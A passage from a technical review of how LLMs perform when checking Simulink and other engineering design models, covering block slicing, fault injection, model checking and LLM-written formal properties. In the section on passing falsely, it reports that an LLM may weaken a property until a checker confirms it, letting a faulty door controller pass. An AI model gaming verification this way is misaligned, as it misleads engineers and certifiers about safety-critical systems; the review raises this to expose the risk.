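To compare a slice with the full diagram, the team used *search-based testing*, an established way to look for faults in Simulink models. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) describes the version the team used. It converts each requirement into a *fitness function*, which takes the signals from one simulation and returns a number. The number is positive if the simulation met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much.

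*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) includes a car model, and one requirement is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The fitness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. If the driver releases the throttle shortly before the 20 seconds are up, the car reaches 119.6 and the fitness is about 0.4. At full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the fitness is about −0.2, so this simulation is a counterexample.

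The reset requirement has the form "if P then Q", where P is "reset is true and BL ≤ ic ≤ TL" and Q is "yout = ic". The fitness over a whole simulation is

f = minₜ max( f₁(t), f₂(t) )

where f₁ is positive when P is false at time t, and f₂ measures how well Q holds at that time. Taking the larger of the two means that the requirement counts as met whenever P is false or Q is true. Taking the minimum over time means that one bad moment makes the whole simulation a violation. If the limits are −10 and 10 and ic is 14, then P is false by a margin of 4, so f₁ is 4 and the value of yout doesn't matter.

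A fitness function lets a program search for violations. Nejati and colleagues used *hill climbing*, which starts from a random input, changes it a little, and keeps the change if the fitness falls. The program stops when the fitness becomes negative or after 150 attempts. They ran the search 30 times for each of 92 requirements in eleven benchmark models, in which the benchmark's owner had planted faults, and found that the models violated 40 of the requirements. The search found 32 of these violations in more than half of the runs, but it found three of them in only one run out of 30, so a search that finds no violation is weak evidence that the model meets the requirement.

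Writing the fitness functions takes skill. Nejati and colleagues first translated all 92 requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for describing signals over time, with help from an industrial partner. Mavridou and colleagues, who work on NASA's requirements tools, couldn't express the ten-second requirement directly in their own requirements language, because its condition must last for ten seconds.

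More recent tools remove some of this work. Formica, George and colleagues (2025), in *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, build the fitness function from a table that engineers can fill in within Simulink. For the reset requirement, an engineer would enter P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition. In tests on 60 combinations of a model and a requirements table, the search found a violation in 85%.

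Luitel and colleagues didn't use a model checker for the comparison because model checkers can't handle Simulink models in general. However, Nejati and colleagues had found that one could determine whether the integrator met four of its five requirements.

### When a slice counts as accurate

Luitel and colleagues ran the full diagram and each slice on 40 test cases that the tool generated for the integrator, then compared the fitness values. A slice counted as accurate if its fitness had the same sign as the full diagram's in every test case, so that both met the requirement or both violated it. Vacuous passes, such as those of an empty slice, counted as inaccurate.

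Suppose GPT-4 leaves out the limiter, which sits between the switch and the output. The repair program then attaches a constant, such as 7, to the output. In a test where reset is true and ic is 4, the full diagram gives 4 and meets the requirement, while the slice gives 7 and violates it. The signs differ, so the slice fails. Any block on the only path to the output is easy to check this way, because leaving it out disconnects everything before it.

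The comparison is less reliable for signals that enter from the side. Suppose GPT-4 includes the switch and the limiter but leaves out the block that carries reset to the switch. The repair program puts a constant there too, and its value depends on whether reset was true in the one random simulation. If the constant is false, the switch never passes on ic, and the slice fails. If it is true, the switch always passes on ic, and the slice agrees with the full diagram in every test of this requirement, because the requirement doesn't apply when reset is false. The same omission therefore passes or fails by chance, and when it passes, the assessor receives an "accurate" slice that doesn't show how reset reaches the switch.

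A simple way to make this stricter is to run the slice with several values for each constant, or with a value that changes during the simulation. If a different value makes the slice disagree with the full diagram, the missing signal matters and the slice is incomplete. In the example, trying both true and false would expose the omission.

Agreement can also be misleading when the full diagram is faulty. If the diagram violates a requirement in all 40 tests, any slice that does the same will count as accurate, even if it does so for an unrelated reason, such as an output stuck at 7. This could well have mattered here, because Nejati and colleagues found violations of three of the five requirements in an integrator with the same number of blocks. The slicing paper doesn't report how often the full diagram violated each requirement in the 40 tests.

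Anyone who repeats the experiment also needs to decide whether a fitness of exactly zero meets the requirement or violates it. The 2019 translation gives "yout = ic" the value −|yout − ic|, which is zero when the two are equal, and counts zero as met. Luitel and colleagues describe zero as a violation. Taken literally, that would make both a correct output (0) and an output that is off by 3 (−3) violations, and the slice without a limiter would pass. Their paper doesn't explain how its code handles this. A small tolerance avoids the problem. With 0.01 − |yout − ic|, the correct output scores 0.01 and the wrong one −2.99.

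### What GPT-4 scored

Of the 180 slices, 83 (46%) were accurate. Merged lists did much better than single lists: 42 of the 45 merged lists were accurate (93%), compared with 41 of the 135 single lists (30%).

The single lists succeeded on only two of the five requirements, with 17 of 27 accurate for the first and 24 of 27 for the second. All 81 lists for the other three failed. Luitel and colleagues don't explain this difference. They also don't print the five requirements under their labels, so a reader can't tell whether the harder ones involve stored values, as the ten-second requirement does.

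The level of detail in the text also made a difference:

| Level of detail | Accurate single lists (of 45) | Accurate merged lists (of 15) | Inaccurate in total (of 60) | Inaccurate because vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: everything | 15 | 14 | 31 | 13 |
| Medium: no layout | 17 | 15 | 28 | 8 |
| Low: names, types, numbers | 9 | 13 | 38 | 22 |

These counts come from the paper's table of individual results. The text lists 30 inaccurate slices for high detail, but only 31 is consistent with the total of 83 accurate slices.

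Luitel and colleagues recommend medium detail and suggest that layout information may cause hallucinations. The evidence for leaving out layout is weak, since high and medium detail differ by only three slices out of 60. The evidence against low detail is stronger. On the only two requirements where any single list succeeded, GPT-4 got 17 of 18 right with medium detail, 15 with high detail and 9 with low detail. Low detail omits the blocks' functional settings, which may explain the lower accuracy.

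The worked example in the prompt didn't clearly help. The N-shot prompt produced 36 inaccurate slices out of 60, compared with 32 for the prompt with no example and 29 for the one with reasoning. At medium detail, the last two prompts each produced 11 accurate slices out of 20. The prompt with reasoning produced somewhat smaller slices, but the prompt itself was longer, which could be a problem for large diagrams.

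Of the 97 inaccurate slices, 54 had the wrong sign in at least one test and 43 were vacuous. Without the rule about vacuous slices, as many as 126 slices (70%) could have counted as accurate. Anyone who uses the sign comparison without this rule could therefore get a much higher score for the same LLM.

### Why merging helped

For the three harder requirements, merging produced 25 accurate slices out of 27, although none of the single lists behind them was accurate. GPT-4 may have made small omissions in different places each time, which merging the lists could fill in. Suppose that a requirement needs eight blocks and each list leaves out one of them at random. Every single list would be incomplete, but three lists would all leave out the same block only once in 64 times, so the merged list would nearly always be complete.

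Merging can only add blocks, however, and adding blocks makes the comparison easier to pass. The complete 57-block diagram would pass every test because it would be compared with itself, but it would save the assessor no reading. An accuracy score for slices therefore needs to be reported alongside their size.

Reassuringly, merged slices in this study were still much smaller than the whole diagram. Accurate slices averaged 10.8 blocks, about a fifth of the diagram, and this average mostly reflects the merged ones. The largest had 22. On the two easier requirements, accurate single lists averaged about 9 blocks and accurate merged lists about 14, so merging added about five blocks.

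The team decided to merge the lists after looking at the results, and they tested merging on the same design model. It is unknown whether three runs would be enough for a diagram with hundreds of blocks. If a block has an unhelpful name and the LLM misses it every time, more runs will not add it. The three merged lists that failed may be examples of this. All three came from the N-shot prompt and were vacuous, as were all the single lists that went into them.

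The study also doesn't compare GPT-4 with slicing tools that don't use an LLM, a comparison Luitel and colleagues list as future work. MathWorks' *Model Simplification with Dependency Analysis* documents one such tool, Simulink's Model Slicer, which works from the dependencies between blocks. It is less likely than an LLM to miss a connection, but it can't interpret a requirement written in plain English, so its slices may be larger.

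Binkley, Gold and colleagues had already combined slicing with execution for ordinary programs in *ORBS*. Their tool repeatedly deletes statements and accepts a deletion only if the shortened program still behaves the same at the point of interest. This standard is stricter than agreement in sign, because the values have to match. ORBS also starts from the complete program and removes what it can, whereas GPT-4 starts from nothing and has to identify everything that belongs in the slice. Without such baselines, the GPT-4 study shows that an LLM can find small slices that pass the tests, but not whether an LLM is the best tool for the job.

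### How much 40 tests can show

Even if a slice agrees with the full diagram in all 40 tests, it could still disagree on other inputs. A short calculation shows how often.

The calculation is the one for repeated trials of an LLM, except that each trial is now one simulation of one slice. Let d be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If the tests are independent random draws, all n of them miss the disagreement with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. To find the largest d that would still have a 5% chance of going unnoticed, set

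(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 40, d is 0.072, so 40 tests without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than about 7% of inputs. The shortcut d ≈ 3/n comes from taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small d the logarithm of 1 − d is about −d, so nd ≈ 3. For 40 tests the shortcut gives 7.5%.

Seven percent is a lot for safety-critical software. A slice that is wrong on one input in 50 would pass 40 such tests about 45% of the time. The risk is greater if an engineer uses the tests to select slices, for instance by asking an LLM repeatedly until a slice passes, because each new candidate adds another chance that a wrong slice passes by luck. The engineer should therefore run a fresh set of tests on the chosen slice.

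Running more tests would be practical, although large models would take longer. In the 2019 experiments, 150 simulations of the integrator took 4.6 minutes, or a little under two seconds each. At that speed, the 3,000 tests needed to bring the bound down to 0.1% would take about an hour and a half for the full diagram and at most about as long for each slice, assuming a smaller model runs no slower.

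The calculation doesn't strictly apply to Luitel and colleagues' tests, because it assumes independent draws from the inputs of interest. Hill climbing makes each new input by changing an earlier one, so its tests are related. The team also used techniques that choose test cases to be as different from one another as possible, so those aren't independent either. Neither method selects inputs in proportion to how often an aircraft would produce them. The study's tests therefore don't support even the 7% figure that 40 random tests could have shown.

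The tests can still be useful, because inputs close to violating a requirement are good places to look for disagreement. At those inputs, a small difference between the slice and the full diagram can change the sign of the fitness value. But the tool generated its tests for the full diagram, so they may be far from the inputs where a particular slice disagrees with it. A search could look for those inputs directly, for instance by trying to make the product of the two fitness values negative, which happens only when their signs differ.

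An assessor can quote a percentage only if the inputs are random. Nejati and colleagues mention *statistical model checking*, which samples simulations at random and draws a probabilistic conclusion from them. That conclusion depends on assumptions about the distribution of inputs in use, which may be hard to justify for a component deep inside a flight computer. An applicant could first search for disagreements and, if none turn up, sample at random to get a bound.

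### Why not test the whole model?

The comparison needs a fitness function for every requirement. Anyone who has these functions can also use them to search the full diagram for violations, without the risk that the LLM has left something out of a slice. Nejati and colleagues found the integrator's three violated requirements this way.

LLMs can also help with direct testing. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had an LLM propose test inputs. After each simulation, the LLM received the fitness value, the output signals, and their values at the moment that determined the fitness, and then proposed another input. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, this method needed fewer simulations on average than existing search tools. On six requirements, the LLM typically found a violation at the first attempt. Unlike conventional search tools, an LLM can use the names of signals. For example, it can guess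 from "throttle" and "speed" that full throttle is likely to break a speed limit.

This use suits LLMs well because a bad suggestion wastes only one simulation, and the simulator confirms a good one, so nobody has to rely on the LLM's reading of the diagram. The LLM can still miss a violation, but so can every other search.

The team had to know the full diagram's result in every test before they could judge the slice accurate, so the slice is no help in finding out whether the design model meets a requirement on particular inputs.

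The slice helps engineers read the diagram. If the full diagram violates a requirement, the test result doesn't show why, but an accurate slice narrows the search for the fault from 57 blocks to about 11. Luitel and colleagues also mention using slices for change impact analysis, which identifies the parts of a model that a changed requirement affects.

An assessor who reads the slice can also work out what it does with values that no test has tried. When reset is true, the switch passes on ic, and the limiter leaves any value within its limits unchanged, so yout equals ic for every permitted value. But this argument is valid for the full diagram only if the slice contains everything that affects yout, and agreement in 40 tests doesn't establish that.

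The constants in the repaired slice could help an assessor check for omissions, although the study doesn't use them this way. Each constant marks a place where the LLM cut the diagram. Blocks outside the slice can affect the output only through those cuts, provided that the repair program has accounted for hidden links such as Goto and From blocks. The paper's example has three cuts, and an assessor could work out whether the missing signal at each one could change yout when reset is true and ic is within the limits. That is much less work than reading the 50 blocks that GPT-4 didn't list. The tool would need to show the constants prominently instead of presenting the slice as a finished model.

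Luitel and colleagues tested only the integrator, so it is still unknown how many cuts a slice of a large industrial diagram would have. Whether a shorter diagram makes people better at finding faults is a separate question, which an earlier experiment examined with human inspectors.

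## Simulation checks on newer models' claims about behaviour and faults

Nobody seems to have repeated the slicing experiment with a newer LLM on Simulink, SCADE or SysML. It is therefore unknown whether a current LLM would find the blocks relevant to the integrator in one attempt, or whether lists from several attempts would still have to be merged.

Researchers have continued to work on the related task of tracing, which links each requirement to the parts of a model that implement it. *AI-Enhanced Requirements Traceability Using MBSE and Large Language Models for Complex Systems* (Legesse and Bicknell, 2025) presented an LLM approach to tracing in large projects. *Using LLMs to Accelerate SysML Model Requirements Gap Analysis* (Hetherington, Paugh and Ahern, 2025) set out to compare a customer's requirements with a supplier's SysML model.

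*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a way to avoid the search by having LLM agents record the links as they build a system model. For the system's architecture, at least 98% of requirements had a link. For its behaviour, the share was only 67% with two of the three LLMs, because the agents linked requirements about transitions but not those about variables, constants and states. An assessor can easily spot a requirement with no link, but it is harder to spot one that links to only some of the relevant elements. The coverage figure doesn't reveal these partial gaps, because a requirement counts as covered if it has just one link.

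Most of the new evidence comes from other tasks, in which LLMs answer questions about diagrams, build diagrams, or predict what happens when something breaks.

### Questions about existing diagrams

Liang and Zhao's test set, SimuBench, contains 5,300 tasks based on textbooks, research papers and real systems such as a German gas network. Some tasks require an LLM to build or edit a Simulink model. Others are questions about a model's structure, parameters or behaviour, each with a reference answer. The paper doesn't explain who wrote these answers or whether anyone ran the Simulink models to obtain them.

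| LLM | Correct answers, up to 12 blocks | Correct answers, more than 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a picture of the diagram | 70.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, given the model file as text | 69.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for Simulink (SimuAgent) | 69.1% | 54.5% |

All of them did much worse on the larger diagrams, which had 13 or more blocks. The 57-block integrator would count as larger. Liang and Zhao give a single score for all questions, so a reader can't tell whether the LLMs understood behaviour or mostly counted components.

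These LLMs were already old when the paper came out in January 2026, and newer ones probably do better. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), LLMs such as Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well on questions about how the programs in a robot exchange messages, despite several hallucinations. But a reader can answer such questions by looking up the connections between the programs, without working out what the robot does.

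One of Liang and Zhao's own examples shows how a false statement about behaviour can go unnoticed. In a summary, their trained LLM called a small circuit a "differentiator or low-pass filter". In this circuit, a voltage source feeds an amplifier through a capacitor, and a resistor connects the amplifier's output back to its input. This makes it a differentiator, whose output is proportional to how fast the input changes. A low-pass filter does nearly the opposite by suppressing fast changes.

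The LLM then rebuilt the circuit from its own summary, and the paper lists the case as a success. Rebuilding required only the parts and connections, which were correct in the summary.

A simulation would have exposed the mistake. If the input is A sin(ωt), the output of this circuit is −RCωA cos(ωt), where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Doubling the frequency therefore doubles the size of the output. In a low-pass filter, the output would shrink or stay about the same.

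### Diagrams that run but don't work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer LLMs build design models in *SimuVerity*. They wrote 101 specifications in ten engineering fields, for systems ranging from batteries to a tiltrotor aircraft. Six agents, each an LLM with access to Simulink, tried three times to build a model from each specification. The researchers then ran each finished model through about six test scenarios that the agent hadn't seen. For the tiltrotor, these included hovering, carrying a different payload and changing to forward flight in wind.

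Of all the attempts, 84% produced a model file and 69% produced a model that ran. Only 48% also passed what the researchers call engineering qualification, a fairly basic check that the model contains the required functions, connects them properly and produces usable results in the tests. Passing doesn't show that the model meets all its requirements.

Qualified models received scores from 0 to 100 on up to six aspects, such as accuracy and robustness, and all other models received zero. The overall score for a task was a weighted geometric mean of the aspect scores, so a zero on any aspect made the overall score zero.

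| | Ran | Qualified | Mean total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 77% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 76% | 41.7 |
| Experts' reference models | 100% | 100% | 96.0 |

The strict scoring rule explains part of the shortfall, since Opus would have scored 50.3 with a simple average of the aspects. But the scores seem to reflect engineering quality, because two experts who rated 30 of the Opus models without seeing the scores ranked them in almost the same order as the scores did. In aerospace, 90% of the Opus models qualified, but the qualified ones averaged only 47.2.

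About 30% of the models that ran failed qualification. This matters to an assessor because a diagram that runs without errors looks finished. Similarly, in 2024, all 180 of GPT-4's slices ran, but fewer than half were accurate.

An assessor also cannot rely on whether a diagram looks familiar. In one round of tests, experts judged that 39 of the 95 models Opus delivered closely resembled the reference design, but seven of those scored zero. One of the seven was a radar model with a sensible layout that estimated distance and speed wrongly. A wheel loader model with a completely different structure from the reference scored 85. Of the 31 models that scored at least 70, the experts judged eight to have severely disordered diagrams. Reliance on resemblance is also a weakness of SimuBench, which grades building tasks partly by similarity to a reference model.

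Zhang and colleagues also tested how much Opus depends on the simulator. On ten tasks it had done well, they took away its ability to run simulations but left the tools for building, inspecting and compiling. Its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9, and the share of qualified models fell from 100% to 13%. Misjudging what the diagram does can't explain the whole drop, because in nearly half of the attempts Opus didn't deliver a model at all. Building a model is also different from explaining an existing one. But if Opus needs a simulator to find out whether its own diagram works, an assessor should be wary of its explanation of someone else's diagram unless it has run that diagram too.

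### Testing a claim about a failure

Hazard analyses contain many claims like "if the speed sensor sticks, the motor stops". Fault injection can test such a claim, but the claim usually needs more detail first.

Take a simple motor controller with a target speed of 100 rpm. Every second, it compares the target with the sensor reading and changes the motor's power by half a percentage point for each rpm of difference. An LLM claims that the motor will stop if the sensor sticks. An engineer could test this as follows:

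1. Make the claim precise. The engineer needs to know when the sensor sticks, at what reading, and how soon the motor should stop. Suppose that the sensor sticks at 90 rpm after 10 seconds, and the motor should stop within the next 30 seconds.
2. Run the model without the fault. The motor settles at 100 rpm with 40% power. If it didn't settle, the engineer couldn't attribute later problems to the sensor.
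3. Replace the sensor signal with a constant 90 from the tenth second, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. The recorded signal should confirm that the fault came on and stayed on.
4. Compare the two runs. The controller now sees a shortfall of 10 rpm that never goes away, so it adds 5 points of power every second and reaches full power after 12 seconds. The motor speeds up, and the claim is false in this case.
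5. Try other readings and conditions. If the sensor sticks at 110 rpm, the controller removes 5 points per second, power reaches zero after 8 seconds, and the motor stops as predicted. If it sticks at exactly 100, nothing happens until the load or the target speed changes.

So the LLM's sentence can be right or wrong depending on a number that it leaves out. Much as with vacuous satisfaction, testing only the reading of 100 could mislead an engineer into concluding that the fault is harmless, when the simulation never put the controller in a situation where the fault mattered.

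### Checking the injected fault

An injected fault is a small model of how something breaks, and it can be wrong. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, looked at this for the motor controller of an electric bicycle, without using an LLM. They selected 13 realistic faults and added them to the Simulink model with MathWorks's fault-injection tool. For each fault, they chose a behaviour, such as noise, a delay or a constant value, and a trigger that switches the fault on.

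The engineer who designed the controller then reviewed the faults. Seven of the 13 were accurate at the first attempt. The other six had minor inaccuracies, which the team corrected. The team had made these errors after spending, by its own estimate, six months learning enough about the bicycle to design the faults.

Fault triggers are easy to get wrong. By default, the tool switches a fault off as soon as its trigger condition is no longer true, so a sensor fault triggered by sudden braking would disappear when the braking ended. The team overlooked a setting that keeps the fault on, and built extra logic into the design model instead, until MathWorks engineers pointed the setting out.

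An LLM that writes both the claim and the simulated fault could easily make the same mistake in both. For example, both might rest on the assumption that a broken speed sensor always reads zero. The simulation result would then match the claim, even if the real sensor tends to freeze at its last reading. Someone who knows the sensor has to check that assumption.

The team also asked the engineer to predict the effect of each fault. The predictions matched the simulations for eight faults and differed, at least in part, for five. For noise on the sensor that tracks the motor's position, the engineer expected very high currents and then a stop. Instead, the simulation aborted because of a bug in the design model. The noisy signal took the value 0, but the model of the power electronics accepted only values from 1 to 6.

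The engineer expected a controller output stuck at a constant value to make the motor accelerate until the fault disappeared. In the simulation, the fault kept switching on and off, and the speed rose and fell with it. The bicycle reached about 40 km/h, above the legal limit of 25 km/h.

These results come from one design model and one engineer, who is also an author of the paper, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But they complicate grading LLMs on failure predictions. If the grader treats an expert's predictions as the correct answers, an LLM's correct prediction could be marked wrong. If the grader uses simulation, a disagreement may come from a badly defined fault or a bug in the design model rather than a mistake by the LLM, and a simulation that aborts doesn't show what the bicycle would do.

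### Assertions by GPT-5 for a motor-control chip

*SafeGen* (Tan, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM-based analysis with simulation for almost 200,000 faults in the design of a chip that controls an electric motor. The design is written in a hardware description language instead of Simulink, but engineers can simulate it together with a model of the motor in much the same way.

GPT-5 first read the design and safety documents, extracted 70 requirements and rated the importance of each from 0 to 4. It then wrote *assertions*, which are formal properties that the working chip should satisfy. In a comparison with two other LLM-based tools, it wrote 976 assertions. Of these, 745 had correct syntax, and a formal tool proved 250 of them for the fault-free design. Some of the unproved assertions may be true but too hard for the tool to prove, while others presumably describe the chip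 incorrectly.

To grade a fault, SafeGen injects it into the design and checks the proved assertions again. If an assertion now fails or holds only vacuously, the fault threatens the requirements linked to that assertion. The fault's score is the sum of the importance ratings of the requirements it threatens.

The researchers then simulated the chip and motor together and counted a fault as critical if it changed the motor's torque by more than 10%. They looked at stuck-at faults, where a wire is fixed at 0 or 1, and bridging faults, where two wires touch.

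| | Stuck-at faults | Bridging faults |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 183,346 | 16,495 |
| Critical in simulation | 4,889 | 794 |
| Flagged by SafeGen | 18,869 | 2,287 |
| Critical and flagged | 3,940 | 656 |

SafeGen therefore found 80.6% of the critical stuck-at faults and 82.6% of the critical bridging faults. It missed 949 and 138 respectively.

Most of the faults it flagged weren't critical in the simulation. These aren't necessarily false alarms, because the formal tool covers every possible input and the simulation used only some. A fault can also break a requirement unrelated to torque.

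A conventional method, which flags any fault whose effect reaches an output of the chip, flagged 39,240 stuck-at faults. The paper's figures imply that these included all 4,889 critical ones. This method looks better here if the aim is to avoid omissions, although its list is twice as long and Tan and colleagues consider it far too pessimistic.

SafeGen's detection rates may also be higher than an ordinary project would get, because GPT-5 read a safety document that such a project might not have. To write it, the researchers had already simulated faults in the same design, at a less detailed level and with the same 10% torque limit. The document described which parts of the chip most influenced torque. The final comparison used separate simulations, but the document had given GPT-5 strong hints about where the critical faults would be.

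The researchers dealt with GPT-5's variability by extracting the requirements 15 times. Ten of the results were nearly identical, and they kept one of those. This makes the output more stable, but unlike merging GPT-4's block lists, it discards an item that only one run found, unless they kept that run.

### What a simulation leaves open

Fault injection tests only the faults that someone has thought of. While discussing the 13 bicycle faults, the engineer thought of others that the design had not accounted for, including battery degradation. Testing faults in combination multiplies the work, since 13 faults make 78 pairs even before their timing is varied. MathWorks's tool also couldn't directly activate two faults on the same signal.

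A simulation also can't show that the design model matches the built system. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write control software for a small processor, then ran it on a simulated processor connected to simulated equipment. A simple data link stood in for the wiring to sensors and motors, so a loose connector or electrical interference couldn't occur unless someone programmed it in. The researchers say simulation doesn't replace tests on the real device. Agreement with a simulation supports an LLM's claim about the physical product only as far as the design model matches that product.

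How much untried inputs matter depends on what the LLM claims. One simulation run is enough to confirm that a stuck sensor can push the modelled bicycle past 25 km/h. One run can also disprove the claim that no sensor fault can do this, but no number of runs can prove that claim for every sensor reading, moment and riding condition.

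## Model checking and formal proof as the test of an LLM's analysis

An engineer needs a formal tool to prove that no sensor fault can push the modelled bicycle past 25 km/h. A model checker can in principle settle such claims, but many design models are too complicated for it to finish. Even when it does finish, its result applies to a formula, which may not mean the same as the sentence it was translated from.

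### A door controller with five states

Take a train with one door. The controller keeps track of whether the train is stopped or moving, whether the door is closed or open, and whether a passenger's request to open it is waiting. Five events can change the state:

- *Press*: when the door is closed, a passenger can press a button, and the controller stores a request.
- *Open*: when a request is waiting and the train is stopped, the controller can open the door, which clears the request.
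- *Close*: the controller can close an open door.
- *Depart*: a stopped train can start moving when the door is closed.
- *Stop*: a moving train can stop.

Three variables with two values each make eight combinations. The model checker starts with a stopped train, a closed door and no request, and follows every possible event until it finds nothing new. It reaches five states:

| State | Train | Door | Request | Next states |
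|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopped | closed | none | 2 (press), 4 (depart) |
| 2 | stopped | closed | waiting | 3 (open), 5 (depart) |
| 3 | stopped | open | none | 1 (close) |
| 4 | moving | closed | none | 5 (press), 1 (stop) |
| 5 | moving | closed | waiting | 2 (stop) |

Suppose an LLM's analysis of the controller includes the claim that the door is never open while the train is moving. An engineer writes this as □(moving → closed), where □ means "at every step". The train moves only in states 4 and 5, and the door is closed in both, so the checker confirms the property.

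Suppose a programmer forgot the condition "the train is stopped" in the Open rule. The door can then open in state 5, which leads to a sixth state where the train is moving with the door open. The checker returns the counterexample press, depart, open. An engineer can replay these three events in a simulator and see that the LLM was wrong.

Larger models need methods other than listing states. *Bounded model checking* looks for a counterexample within a fixed number of steps. If it finds none, a longer run could still contain one, as *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) explains. With a bound of two steps, it would miss the fault in the door controller, because the shortest counterexample has three events. *Induction* covers runs of any length. It shows that the property always holds in the original controller, because it holds at the start and no event leads from a state that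 satisfies it to one that doesn't. The door can open only when the train is stopped, and the train can depart only when the door is closed.

### Two ways to pass falsely

Suppose another requirement is that the door must stay open if a passenger presses the button while it is open. An LLM formalises this as "whenever the door is open and a request is waiting, the door is still open at the next step". The checker confirms that the original controller satisfies this property. But that controller ignores the button while the door is open, so an open door and a waiting request never occur together. The property therefore passes vacuously, which hides the fact that the door may close on somebody who has just pressed the button.

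Vacuous passes were a problem long before LLMs. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), IBM's hardware engineers found that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs.

A weakened property can be harder to spot. Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *UPPAAi*, warn that an LLM may weaken a property until it passes. Suppose an LLM has to get all properties of the faulty controller to pass. □(moving → closed) fails, so the LLM adds a condition:

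□(moving and request waiting → closed)

In words, the door of a moving train stays closed even if a passenger has asked for it to open. The checker confirms this for the faulty controller, even though its door still opens during the journey. The formula sounds sensible, perhaps even stricter than the one before, but it misses the fault because opening the door clears the request, so the condition no longer applies once the door is open. A vacuity check wouldn't reveal the problem, because a moving train with a waiting request does occur, in state 5.

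### Grading LLMs against exact answers

Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the questions themselves and computing the answers with a formal tool. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) does this for decision policies, which are rules that choose an action in each state. Machine learning often produces policies that people can't read, so some developers ask an LLM to explain the choices. The explanation depends on facts such as which action is best or whether success is still possible.

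The researchers computed these facts with Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance. Storm calculates the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state, and the same probability for each action if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally. The seven environments included river-crossing and water-measuring puzzles, a factory schedule with uncertain job durations, and a dam with uncertain inflow. The researchers used up to 20 cases per type of question and preferred difficult ones, such as two states with nearly equal chances of success.

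| | All seven environments | Wolf, goat and cabbage | Factory schedule | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Qwen3.5 was almost perfect on the river-crossing puzzle, which probably appeared many times in its training data, but barely beat random answers on the factory schedule. An assessor's models are more like the schedule and the dam. One type of question, close to what a hazard analyst asks, was whether a group of states contained a dead end, from which success is no longer possible. Half of the groups contained one, so Qwen3.5's score of 0.50 in both the factory and the dam was no better than guessing.

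The scores aren't quite pass rates, because near misses on the probability questions must have earned partial credit. Gross and Spieker describe a probability answer as correct only if it equals Storm's result, but random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on these questions. The questions also concern the best possible behaviour in each environment. Gross and Spieker note that the same method would work for the behaviour of a particular policy, which is closer to what an assessor would ask about a controller, but they didn't test this.

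Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Imandra CodeLogician*, wrote 50 Python state machines that look more like control software, including a reactor safety system and a warehouse controller. They asked three questions about each, such as how many distinct behaviours it has or whether it can violate a safety property. In one condition, an LLM answered from the code alone. In the other, the program was first translated into the language of ImandraX, a reasoning engine that divides all possible inputs into regions within which the program behaves the same way, and proves or refutes properties. An LLM then wrote the answer from the engine's results.

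On their own, the five LLMs averaged between 0.53 and 0.60 out of 1, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. They did best on control flow, such as which condition takes precedence (0.75), and worst on the number of distinct behaviours (0.19). However, the scoring of these counts is harsh, because an answer that is off by three gets a third of a point whether the correct number is 5 or 500.

Imandra, the company that develops the engine, ran the study and used the engine-based answers as the answer key. Those answers scored 1.0 by definition, so the gap to the second condition isn't a measured result. If a program was translated incorrectly, the key was wrong too. Four other LLMs marked the answers.

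Still, because the engine lists every region, the study could measure how much the LLMs left out, which is usually hard to do. On average, they covered only about half of the scenarios (0.49). They scored 0.64 for reaching the right conclusion, for example on whether a property can be violated. The paper describes two serious wrong conclusions, one about a data protection system and one about a self-driving system. In both, the LLM reported a possible violation of a property that always holds. Such a false alarm takes up an assessor's time. It would be more useful to know how often the LLMs missed a possible violation, but the paper doesn't give that number.

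### LLM-written properties compared with existing ones

Certification also requires someone to write the properties to be checked. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) tests an LLM on this task with nine of the Lockheed Martin models, including the integrator. Engineers had already formalised most of the 58 requirements for CoCoSim, a NASA toolchain. CoCoSim uses Lustre, a precisely defined language for programs that run in steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each requirement in English, together with C code generated from the Simulink model. It wrote a semi-formal version of the requirement and then wrote assertions in the code, and the program verifier ESBMC checked those assertions.

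People then compared Claude's properties with the Lustre ones by hand and judged 46 of the 58 (79%) to be logically equivalent. The engineers had been unable to formalise four of the requirements, so only 54 of Claude's properties had a counterpart, and 46 of those is 85%.

Wang and colleagues count two misreadings and two missing assumptions among the rest. They discuss one of each:

- *Misreading.* One model compares three redundant signals. The document described a "miscompare" simply as a difference between the signals. The code does something more specific: if one signal differs from the other two, it uses the majority value and marks the odd one as faulty. Claude followed the document, which was partly wrong.
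- *Missing assumption.* For an airspeed monitor, the engineers had assumed that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero. The document doesn't state this, and Claude didn't add it.

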